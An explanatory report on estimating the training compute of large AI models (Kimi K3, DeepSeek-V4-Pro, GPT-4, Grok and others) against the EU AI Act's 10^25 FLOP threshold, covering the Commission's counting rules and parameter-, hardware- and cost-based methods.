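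The documentation gives no token count, though Mistral may have published one elsewhere, possibly in the model card that accompanies the weights. Kimi K2 was trained on about half the data that Large 4 would have needed to reach the threshold, while another developer used more than that amount, 36 trillion tokens, for a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. Either amount is plausible for a large model in 2026, so this method can't settle the case without a token count. A pre-training token count would also leave out the three more weeks of reinforcement learning that, according to Mistral's announcement, the company gave the preview version before releasing the weights. Mistral did disclose the number of chips and the approximate training time, which allow a different kind of estimate.

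Kimi K3 is closer to the threshold. With 104.2 billion active parameters, it would reach 10^25 FLOP at 16.0 trillion tokens, only 3% more than the 15.5 trillion used for Kimi K2. If Moonshot had trained K3 on the same amount of data as K2, pre-training would come to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, just under the threshold. The compute for attention, which the rule leaves out, could close the gap. It may add less than it did for Llama, because most of K3's layers use a form of attention whose compute per token does not grow with the context. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which examined the released files, reports that only 24 of the 93 layers compare each token with the whole context.

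Moonshot probably used more data for K3, though, since the model has more than three times as many active parameters as Kimi K2. At K2's ratio of about 475 tokens per active parameter, K3 would have been trained on almost 50 trillion tokens, which would have taken 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. K3 is therefore probably above the threshold. The token count from Moonshot's technical report, if it gives one, would settle the matter, but the summary by arxiviq doesn't include it. The summary reports a 2.5-fold gain in "scaling efficiency" over K2, but this describes how much performance Moonshot got from its compute, so it can't replace the token count.

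The same reasoning works for other recent open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists total and active parameter counts for several of them, but not token counts. The table below gives each model's break-even token count. It also gives a range for each model's pre-training compute, assuming the developer used between 15.5 trillion tokens, the count for Kimi K2, and 36 trillion, the highest count among the Commission's examples.

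| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens needed for 10^25 FLOP | FLOP at 15.5 to 36 trillion tokens | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104.2 billion | 16 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^25 | 31 to 72 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 32 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 | 15 to 36 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 40 trillion | 3.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | 12 to 29 |
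| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 to 8.6 × 10^24 | 12 to 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 320 billion | 18 billion | 93 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 to 3.9 × 10^24 | 5 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 104 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24 | 5 to 11 |

The range is only a guide, since developers can train on more than 36 trillion tokens or repeat the same data. GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would need more than two and a half times the upper figure to reach the threshold, so their pre-training very likely stayed below it. MiMo-V2.6-Pro and GLM-5.3 would cross it with only 10% and 16% more data than the upper figure, respectively, and compute used after pre-training could make up a difference of that size. The developers' technical reports are worth checking for these models, because an actual token count would replace the range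 with a single number.

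## What the EU's total includes besides pre-training

A 6ND estimate usually covers only pre-training. This made no difference for GPT-3, which had no post-training to add, or for Llama 3.1 405B, whose pre-training alone took nearly four times the threshold. It matters for models whose pre-training ends just below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026. The 6ND rule puts that model's pre-training 3% below 10^25 FLOP, so whether it crosses the threshold depends on what other compute counts.

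### The Commission's counting rules

Article 51(2) sets a threshold for "cumulative" compute but doesn't list what to include. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes any compute used to directly update the model's parameters, as in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

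Developers often train on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must also count the operations used to generate it before training, even for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The operations for all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

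Discarded samples can account for most of the compute. Generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so a developer that keeps one generated token in ten uses 20N operations on generation for every 6N on training.

The EU's total includes the compute used to train any weights a developer reuses, whether the developer merges several models by averaging their parameters or starts training from an existing model. A company that takes a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has a model above the threshold.

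The Commission lets providers leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data;
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers look for harmful behaviour;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help only through what people learn from them;
- training the parent models used in distillation, a technique in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs;
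- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

The list may change as the technology does. If a developer rejects 90% of a batch of synthetic data and trains on the rest, the compute used to generate the whole batch counts, but none of it counts if the developer rejects the entire batch as a failed experiment. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened.

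For the lower mark of 10^23 FLOP, the annex includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The same model can therefore have two official totals, and the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts only toward the total for systemic risk.

The total can also keep growing after release. The European Commission treats all further development by the same provider after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a model released at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP can cross the threshold months later through an update. Different rules apply when another company modifies the model.

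### The 30% margin

Providers can use any estimation method as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the figure they report. If they report 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission allows this much error because precise figures can be hard to get, especially before training ends.

The margin applies to the accuracy of the estimate, so the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP rather than rising to 1.3 × 10^25. With this margin, the true total is certain to be below the threshold only if the estimate is under about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and certain to be above it only if the estimate is over about 1.43 × 10^25. Estimates between those values, about 24 to 45 times GPT-3's training compute, are inconclusive.

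### A narrower way of counting

The external study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed a different test. Under this test, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why they included the second question. Choosing one move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, because the system searched through possible continuations. Training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP, roughly 500 times less. The positions came from the system's own level of play at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different model. Erben and colleagues therefore count the search, which made up more than 99% of the computation.

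By the same reasoning, they recommend leaving out synthetic data that other models could use just as well. Like text written by people, such data keeps its value outside the training run, and it is hard to tell from a dataset which model generated it. They also think it would be unfair to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. The compute behind each sample depends on how strictly the developer filters, so a provider can't calculate it from the finished dataset. UltraFeedback, a popular synthetic dataset, came from 17 models, many of them closed, with undisclosed compute.

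These are good practical objections, but Erben and colleagues concede that they fit poorly with the recital, which explicitly names synthetic data generation. The Commission followed the recital and exempted only public data, which creates an odd incentive to publish. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens of training data, which takes 10^24 FLOP. The developer has to count this compute if it keeps the data private, but apparently not if it publishes the data.

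| Activity | Counts for the Commission? | Counts for Erben and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | Yes, with discarded samples | No |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No |
| Training separate models and then merging them | Yes | Yes, with any shared base counted once |
| Failed experiments | No | No |
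| Training a separate teacher model for distillation | No | No |
| Running the teacher during distillation | Probably, under the general rule | Yes |

Erben and colleagues would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. They chose 20% because a difference of about 18% remained even after they averaged estimates made from parameters with estimates made from chips, so they saw no point in tracking anything smaller. The regulator could still ask for a particular technique to be counted, since one that uses little compute can add a dangerous capability.

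That allowance would suit a threshold meant to separate models by factors of ten, which is roughly how they saw the EU's threshold. They recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. But the allowance is generous near the threshold, where a developer whose model used 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in total could leave out a fifth and report exactly 10^25. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption, only the 30% margin on the estimate as a whole.

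### How much compute post-training takes

Published figures for post-training range from almost nothing to about a fifth of the total. The lowest one in Erben and colleagues' study comes from Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B that the American institute AllenAI trained further. One step used pairs of better and worse answers to teach the model which kind to prefer. It covered about 150 million tokens at 8 operations per parameter, 6 for training the model and 2 for running a fixed reference copy on the same pairs:

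8 × 405 billion × 150 million ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 0.001% of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP that went into the original model, yet it raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The figure covers only one step, though. It leaves out the earlier fine-tuning and the compute used to write the answers, which Erben and colleagues regard as reusable data. Under the Commission's rules, the compute used to write the answers would count unless the answers were public.

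Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took an estimated 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1% of pre-training. The estimate uses a guess for the number of examples per training step, based on the setting Meta used in pre-training, so the real total could be quite different.

DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model trained to reason in writing before answering, has the highest post-training share. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of its compute went into post-training, a shift they say they probably wouldn't have expected a year earlier. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1's post-training would then have taken more than twice GPT-3's training compute, roughly 6.6 to 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, depending on whether the 20% refers to pre-training or to the total.

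| Training | Post-training compute (FLOP) | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 405B, preference step only | 5 × 10^20 | 0.001% |
| Llama 3 405B, fine-tuning | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 to 8.2 × 10^23 | 20% to 25% |

Three examples are too few to establish a typical share, and none is from 2026, but they suggest that reasoning models need a much larger correction than ordinary chatbots. Adding 1% to a pre-training estimate rarely changes a classification, but adding 20% would put any model with more than about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training over the threshold.

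### DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. The model card from DeepSeek gives "more than 32T" training tokens for V4-Pro and a smaller model, V4-Flash, together. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), separates the two, with 32 trillion tokens for Flash and 33 trillion for Pro:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

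The estimate is 30.9 times GPT-3's training compute, while the threshold is 31.8 times. The shortfall is 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than one GPT-3. Using 32 trillion tokens would lower the estimate to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and nearly double the shortfall. Rounding in the published numbers can't explain the shortfall, because even 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens give only 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, is far below the threshold at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

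The 6ND rule leaves out attention, but we can roughly estimate how much compute it adds from V4-Pro's published dimensions. Each layer has 128 attention heads, and each head compares tokens using lists of 512 numbers. Comparing a token with one earlier item therefore takes about 4 × 128 × 512, or 262,000, operations per layer in the forward pass. To save work, about half of the 61 layers merge every 4 tokens into one item before comparing, and the others merge every 128. Every layer also compares each token with the most recent 128 tokens individually.

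Training started on sequences of about 4,096 tokens. At that length, the average token attends to about 640 items in a layer of the first type and 144 in one of the second. Across all layers, this takes about 6.2 billion operations per token, or 6% of the 98 billion that the parameters require. Adding 6% to the compute for all of pre-training would bring it to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

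The true share could be lower, because DeepSeek packed shorter documents together and kept the model from comparing tokens across them, or higher, because later stages used sequences of up to a million tokens. Two smaller corrections roughly offset each other. V4-Pro has an extra module that predicts one more token ahead, and training it may add about 3%. The 49 billion parameters may include an input embedding table that needs hardly any arithmetic, in which case the rule's result would be about 2% too high.

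The 6ND figure is therefore too rough to show that V4-Pro's pre-training falls below the threshold. The European Commission offers the 6ND rule only for some dense models, so a provider estimating compute from a design like V4-Pro's would have to count the operations in each pass, including attention.

### How little post-training would close the gap

Even if the 6ND figure were exactly right, a modest amount of post-training would take V4-Pro over the line. The missing 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP is 3% of pre-training. How many tokens that represents depends on what the developer does with each one:

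| Work per generated token | Operations per token | Generated tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro generates it | 2N | 3.0 trillion |
| V4-Pro generates it and trains on one in ten | 2.6N on average | 2.3 trillion |
| V4-Pro generates it and trains on it | 8N | 0.76 trillion |
| V4-Pro generates it, one teacher of the same size scores it, and V4-Pro trains on it | 10N | 0.61 trillion |

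The 0.76 trillion tokens in the third row are only 2.3% of the number V4-Pro processed in pre-training, but that is still a lot of text compared with older fine-tuning. The Llama estimate above assumes about 144 billion tokens, and training V4-Pro on that many would take 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, a seventh of the gap. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems could close the gap. If DeepSeek spent half as much compute on V4-Pro's post-training as it seems to have spent on R1's, and all of it counted toward the EU's total, V4-Pro would be over the threshold.

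Synthetic data in the pre-training set could have the same effect. If a model of V4-Pro's size had written 3 trillion of the 33 trillion tokens, generating them would have raised the total to 10^25 FLOP. If nine in ten generated samples had been discarded, 0.3 trillion tokens in the training set would have been enough. There is no sign that synthetic data was generated on this scale. DeepSeek's technical documentation (2026) describes the pre-training data as primarily public and licensed material. It also lists "N/A" under model dependencies, which suggests that V4 did not start from older weights. If it had started from DeepSeek-V3, the extra 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would have raised the total to 1.3 × 10^25.

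### Why distillation matters for the count

It is unclear how much of V4-Pro's post-training counts towards the EU's total because of how DeepSeek organised it. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company first trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. Each began as a copy of the pre-trained model and went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then combined more than ten of them into one model by distillation. The final model wrote its own answers and, for each token, learned to bring its predictions closer to those of the specialist in that subject.

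The Commission excludes the training of parent models used in distillation, and the specialists fit that description. On this reading, their reinforcement learning does not count toward V4-Pro's total, although it is probably where the model acquired much of its reasoning ability. The distillation itself still counts. In this step, the student generates text, the teachers process it and the student trains on the result. The last row of the table above assumes that one teacher scores each token. If ten teachers scored every token, the compute per token would rise to 28N, and about 0.22 trillion tokens would close the gap.

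The exclusion makes the total depend on how the developer combines its specialists. Suppose DeepSeek trained ten of them, and each generated and trained on 76 billion tokens. Together they would use 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is how far the model falls short of the threshold. The Commission's rules would count all of this compute if DeepSeek had merged the specialists' weights, bringing the model to the threshold, but they exclude it because DeepSeek distilled the specialists instead.

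The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which seems to cover a model that learns from versions of itself. There is still an argument for counting the specialists' training. Each specialist is V4-Pro's own pre-trained model with more training, and the guidelines treat any development by the provider after pre-training as part of the same model's life. They also say that, as a general rule, everything that contributed to the model's capabilities counts. The specific exclusion is a stronger basis than the general rule, though the Commission could read the exclusion more narrowly if companies used distillation to stay below the threshold. Erben and colleagues also name distillation among the problems their framework leaves open.

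It is also unclear whether the compute used to train DeepSeek's reward model counts. For tasks without a simple right answer, the company used reinforcement learning to train the same model both to write answers and to judge them. The Commission excludes the training of reward models, even when the reward model and the main model are the same. But it also says that any compute directly contributing to parameter updates should count, and here the same updates improve both the model's ability to write answers and its ability to judge them.

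The technical report's post-training sections describe these methods in detail but give no token counts, so outsiders can't calculate either version of the total.

### Where this leaves V4-Pro

Applying the Commission's 30% margin to the 6ND figure gives a range of 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, with the threshold well inside it. The best guess is above the middle of this range because including most of the known omissions would raise the total. Attention could bring the total up to the threshold without any post-training, and the distillation stage adds more even if the specialists' compute doesn't count. V4-Pro's cumulative compute is therefore probably above 10^25 FLOP, but not by enough to be sure.

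The total may also have grown since April. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, lists the April release as a preview and dates the official version, V4-Pro-0813, to 13 August 2026. If the official version builds on the same pre-training run, any training DeepSeek did in between counts towards the same model.

The Commission expects providers to estimate their total before pre-training, so DeepSeek would have had to consider the compute beyond pre-training at the start. A company planning 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and a long post-training programme could probably foresee that its model would likely cross the threshold. The classification matters to DeepSeek because it released V4 under an open-source licence and could lose the exemptions that come with it.

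It is unclear whether DeepSeek has notified the Commission. Its technical documentation calls V4 a "general-purpose AI model", the Act's term, but gives no compute figure and does not mention systemic risk. It is also unclear whether Epoch AI includes V4-Pro in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates compute from parameters and data where it can, and does not list fine-tuned versions of a model separately.

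Before V4 came out, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". The Commission might therefore designate V4-Pro as a systemic-risk model even if DeepSeek showed that the model's total compute was below 10^25 FLOP.

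## Estimates from chips, training time and cost

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter and token counts. Sometimes, though, it becomes known which chips they used, how long a run took or what it cost. Outsiders can turn this into an estimate, because training compute is also the number of operations the chips performed:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The peak is the theoretical top speed of one chip, which the manufacturer publishes. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines allows both this method and counting operations from a model's architecture.

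Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills its database, works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer reported about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the number of V100 chips multiplied by the number of days. With a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is about a fortieth of GPT-3's:

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

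### Utilisation and number formats

Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language model training between 20% and 60%, while Epoch AI uses 30% to 50% for large runs. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* concluded in January 2023 that about 60% was the upper limit on NVIDIA's A100 chips. GPT-3's chips ran at about 20%, the bottom of Erben and colleagues' range.

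If a run's utilisation is unknown, 35% is a reasonable guess. If the true value is between 20% and 60%, the guess is off by a factor of at most 1.75. There is little data for a better guess. When Epoch AI studied what drives the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. The estimates rose by about 10% a year.

It is easy to make a bigger mistake with the peak speed. Halving the number of bits used for each number typically doubles a chip's speed, so the peak in the formula has to match the format the developer used. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, the successor to the A100, gives an 8-bit speed that assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips half the multiplications. Developers generally can't use sparsity in training, so the relevant speed is half the advertised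 one.

| Speed used for one H100 | FLOP/s | Chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 6.9 million |
| 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 3.5 million |
| 8-bit with sparsity (usually wrong for training) | 4 × 10^15 | 1.7 million |

The EU counts operations toward its threshold without weighting them by precision. An 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one, so a company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can reach the threshold in half the time on the same chips. Epoch AI doesn't weight operations by precision either. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If a run uses different formats in different phases, each phase needs its own calculation.

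### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based estimates with parameter-based ones for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression between the two sets of estimates had an R² of 0.897, where 1 is a perfect fit.

That R² is less reassuring for models near the threshold. If the models in a sample differ in compute by factors of a hundred or a thousand, two methods can rank them almost perfectly and still disagree by 40% about each one. Near the threshold, a 40% difference could change a model's classification, since one method might give 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.2 × 10^25. Compute is also easier to estimate for these 23 models because their developers published the inputs. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found differences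 of up to a factor of two when researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

Epoch AI prefers parameter-based estimates because hardware-based ones usually require a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, who can ask the company for its utilisation. The hardware method also reveals less about the model's design, and it covers every technique that ran on the chips without a formula for each. But it can't separate computation that counts towards the EU's total from computation that doesn't.

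### GPT-4 from leaked figures

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, or the inputs needed to calculate it. The usual estimate goes back to a report that July by two analysts at SemiAnalysis. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, credit "many sources", none of them named, and keep the details behind a paywall. These soon leaked on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). One repost, *GPT-4 Tokens*, gives about 25,000 A100s, 90 to 100 days and a utilisation of 32% to 36%. With 95 days, a utilisation of one third and the A100's 16-bit peak, the formula gives:

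25,000 × (8.2 × 10^6 seconds) × (312 × 10^12) × 1/3 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about 67 times GPT-3's training compute and a little over twice the threshold. Epoch AI lists the same figure. Only one of the four inputs, the peak speed, comes from an official source. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Value used | Source | Alternative value | Total with the alternative | Value that would give 10^25 FLOP |
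|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | Leak | 20,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 11,700 |
| Days | 95 | Leak | 120 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 45 |
| Utilisation | 33% | Leak | 20% | 1.3 × 10^25 | 16% |
| Peak FLOP/s | 312 × 10^12 | Manufacturer | 624 × 10^12 (counting sparsity by mistake) | 4.3 × 10^25 | 146 × 10^12 |

GPT-4 would fall below the threshold if any one of the leaked inputs were more than twice its true value. Smaller overestimates in several inputs could also put it below. For example, 20,000 chips running for 80 days at 25% utilisation would perform 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold, but at 20% utilisation they would perform 8.6 × 10^24, below it.

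According to the same leak, GPT-4 has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, sends each token through two of them, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. The two active experts alone give 6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion = 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the parts of the model that every token uses would add to this. The result agrees well with the hardware estimate, but both rely on the same leak, and somebody may have calculated one set of numbers from the other, as happened with GPT-3's training time.

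Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of its "speculative" grade, whose 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in each direction. For GPT-4, that would run from about twice GPT-3's compute to 65 times the EU threshold. That range seems much too wide if the leak is genuine, because the inputs would have to be wildly wrong to produce either extreme. A factor of two either way seems more realistic, and its low end would still put GPT-4 just above the threshold.

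### From dollars to FLOP

If a developer reveals only what a run cost, dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. Clark calculated the cost of reaching the EU threshold at 2024 prices. With H100s at $2 an hour, 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes 3.47 million chip-hours and costs $6.9 million. He adds 50% for bugs and other problems, which brings the cost to $10.4 million. With 16-bit numbers, both costs double. A company that spent several tens of millions of dollars on H100 time for a single run has therefore probably passed the threshold.

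Anthropic's comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, suggest that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimates that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and lists 3.4 × 10^25 as the model's value. The range is wide because the phrase is vague and Anthropic didn't give the price of compute, the number format or the utilisation. The combinations below are illustrations, not Epoch's inputs, but each is plausible for H100s and together they cover about the same range.

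| Spending | Price per chip-hour | Format | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $3 | 16-bit | 30% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| $50 million | $2 | 16-bit | 40% | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| $60 million | $2 | 8-bit | 50% | 1.1 × 10^26 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably above the threshold, but the lowest estimate is only 10% above it. If training had cost $20 million, the estimate in the first row would be 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

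Epoch used the same method for Mistral Large, the flagship model of the French company Mistral in early 2024. It combined the known training cost with the hourly rate of Scaleway, a cloud provider, and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If Mistral paid 15% more per hour, it would have got only 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the same budget, which is below the threshold. For Mistral Large 2, Epoch also used details of the training cluster and benchmark imputation, and estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

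People also use "training cost" for different things. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the price of buying the chips from the amortised cost, which is the share of the chips' value that a run uses up. It finds that renting the same chip-hours at cloud prices costs about twice the amortised amount on average. The next table converts published dollar figures for GPT-4 to FLOP, treating each as if it were the rental bill for the final run, at $1 per A100-hour and one-third utilisation.

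| Dollar figure | What it covers | FLOP if treated as the rental bill |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Amortised hardware and energy, final run | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| $63 million | Renting the chips for the final run | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| $90 million | Amortised hardware, whole development | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Over $400 million | OpenAI's spending on compute and data in 2022 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| $800 million | Buying the chips and network | 3.0 × 10^26 |

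The $63 million comes from the leak and is the right kind of figure to convert into FLOP, although it doesn't quite match the leak's other numbers, since 25,000 chips running for 100 days is 60 million chip-hours. The $400 million also comes from leaks, which *Report on Frontier Model Training* uses to argue that GPT-4 cost about half a billion dollars in total. That may be a fair estimate of what the company spent, but converting it into FLOP would overstate the training run's compute several times over.

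Dividing a project's whole budget by the price of a chip-hour tends to give too high an estimate, even when the budget is accurate, because the budget includes computation that the EU leaves out, such as failed experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, the final run used 37% of the project's energy.

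### Comparisons with another model

Some developers compare their model's compute with a competitor's. Inflection AI wrote that Inflection-2.5 used "40% of the compute of GPT-4", which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. This is below the threshold, but Epoch lists the model at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Inflection had reported that figure for its previous model, Inflection-2, and Epoch assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute because it scores better on a range of benchmarks.

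Epoch's assumption is reasonable but not compelling, since developers can improve a model without using more compute. The GPT-4 leak implies 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and 40% of any figure in that range is below 10^25. But Inflection had no official figure for GPT-4 to compare with, so its 40% may rest on a different estimate from Epoch's. If Inflection built the new model by training Inflection-2 further, the older model's compute counts too, and the total is above the threshold whatever the 40% meant. Otherwise, the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the model is above the threshold. The Act's presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, so a total of exactly 10^25 wouldn't trigger it.

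The same problem affects any chain of ratios, including one that starts at GPT-3. By the hardware estimate, GPT-4 took about 67 times GPT-3's compute. Inflection-2.5, at 40% of GPT-4's compute, would then be at 27 times GPT-3's, below the threshold of 32 times. But Patel and Wong also write that OpenAI wanted to scale up 100 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Someone who used 100 as the actual ratio would put Inflection-2.5 at 40 times GPT-3's compute, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and classify it as above the threshold. GPT-3's compute is known to within about 5%, but the estimate loses that precision in the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

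Errors multiply along a chain of ratios. If three ratios are each uncertain by a factor of 1.4, the result could be off by a factor of 2.7 in the worst case, or about 1.8 if the errors are independent. Starting from the nearest model with a reliable figure is therefore better. What the developer means by "compute" also matters, because ten times the budget or chips may not mean ten times the FLOP.

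### Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and later models

The largest models of early 2025 are easy to classify, even though the hardware evidence is rough. Epoch AI puts Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,460 times GPT-3. It based the estimate on the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. xAI's cluster in Memphis had reached 100,000 H100s by July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. That many chips, using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, would need about 133 days to perform 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is long for a training run but believable. Even if the estimate were 31 times too high, the error that Epoch's widest grade allows, Grok 3 would still be above the threshold at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

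Whether Grok 4 exceeds the threshold can be judged without a precise estimate. If xAI built it from Grok 3's weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts towards its total and already exceeds the threshold. If xAI trained it from scratch, Grok 4 would fall below the threshold only if it used less than about 2% of Grok 3's compute, which is very unlikely for a successor.

Two methods give very different estimates of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that the company used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends 5.7 × 10^26. Epoch's list of models above the threshold gives only 6.4 × 10^25, apparently imputed from benchmark scores. The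 low hardware estimate would match this figure if utilisation had been about 21%. The difference doesn't affect the classification, since 40,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 10^25 FLOP in about a week.

GPT-5 came out after GPT-4.5, in August 2025, but probably took less compute. OpenAI had found that it could greatly improve a model by training it to reason, without pre-training a larger one. Epoch presumes that OpenAI built its earlier reasoning models, such as o1, on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and that the extra training took 1% to 30% of the original compute. Epoch's high estimate for GPT-4o is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5 started from a model of that scale, adding 30% would bring the total to 6.5 × 10^25. Even if the reasoning training took as much compute as pre-training, the total would be 10^26, which is less than the low hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5.

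The weak point in this argument is GPT-5's starting model, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The comparison would also be close if GPT-4.5's true training compute were 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Either way, a higher version number is poor evidence of more training compute.

Much less information is available about closed models from 2026. On 24 November 2026, Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP still had no entry for GPT-5, Grok 4 or any model released that year. The information Epoch has published for 2026 is mostly about the companies' chips.

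### What a company's chips can rule out

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. The last column shows how long each company's entire capacity would take to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

| Developer | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
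|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 4.0 hours |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 4.4 hours |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 5.8 hours |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 7.0 hours |
| SpaceXAI (maker of Grok) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 11.3 hours |

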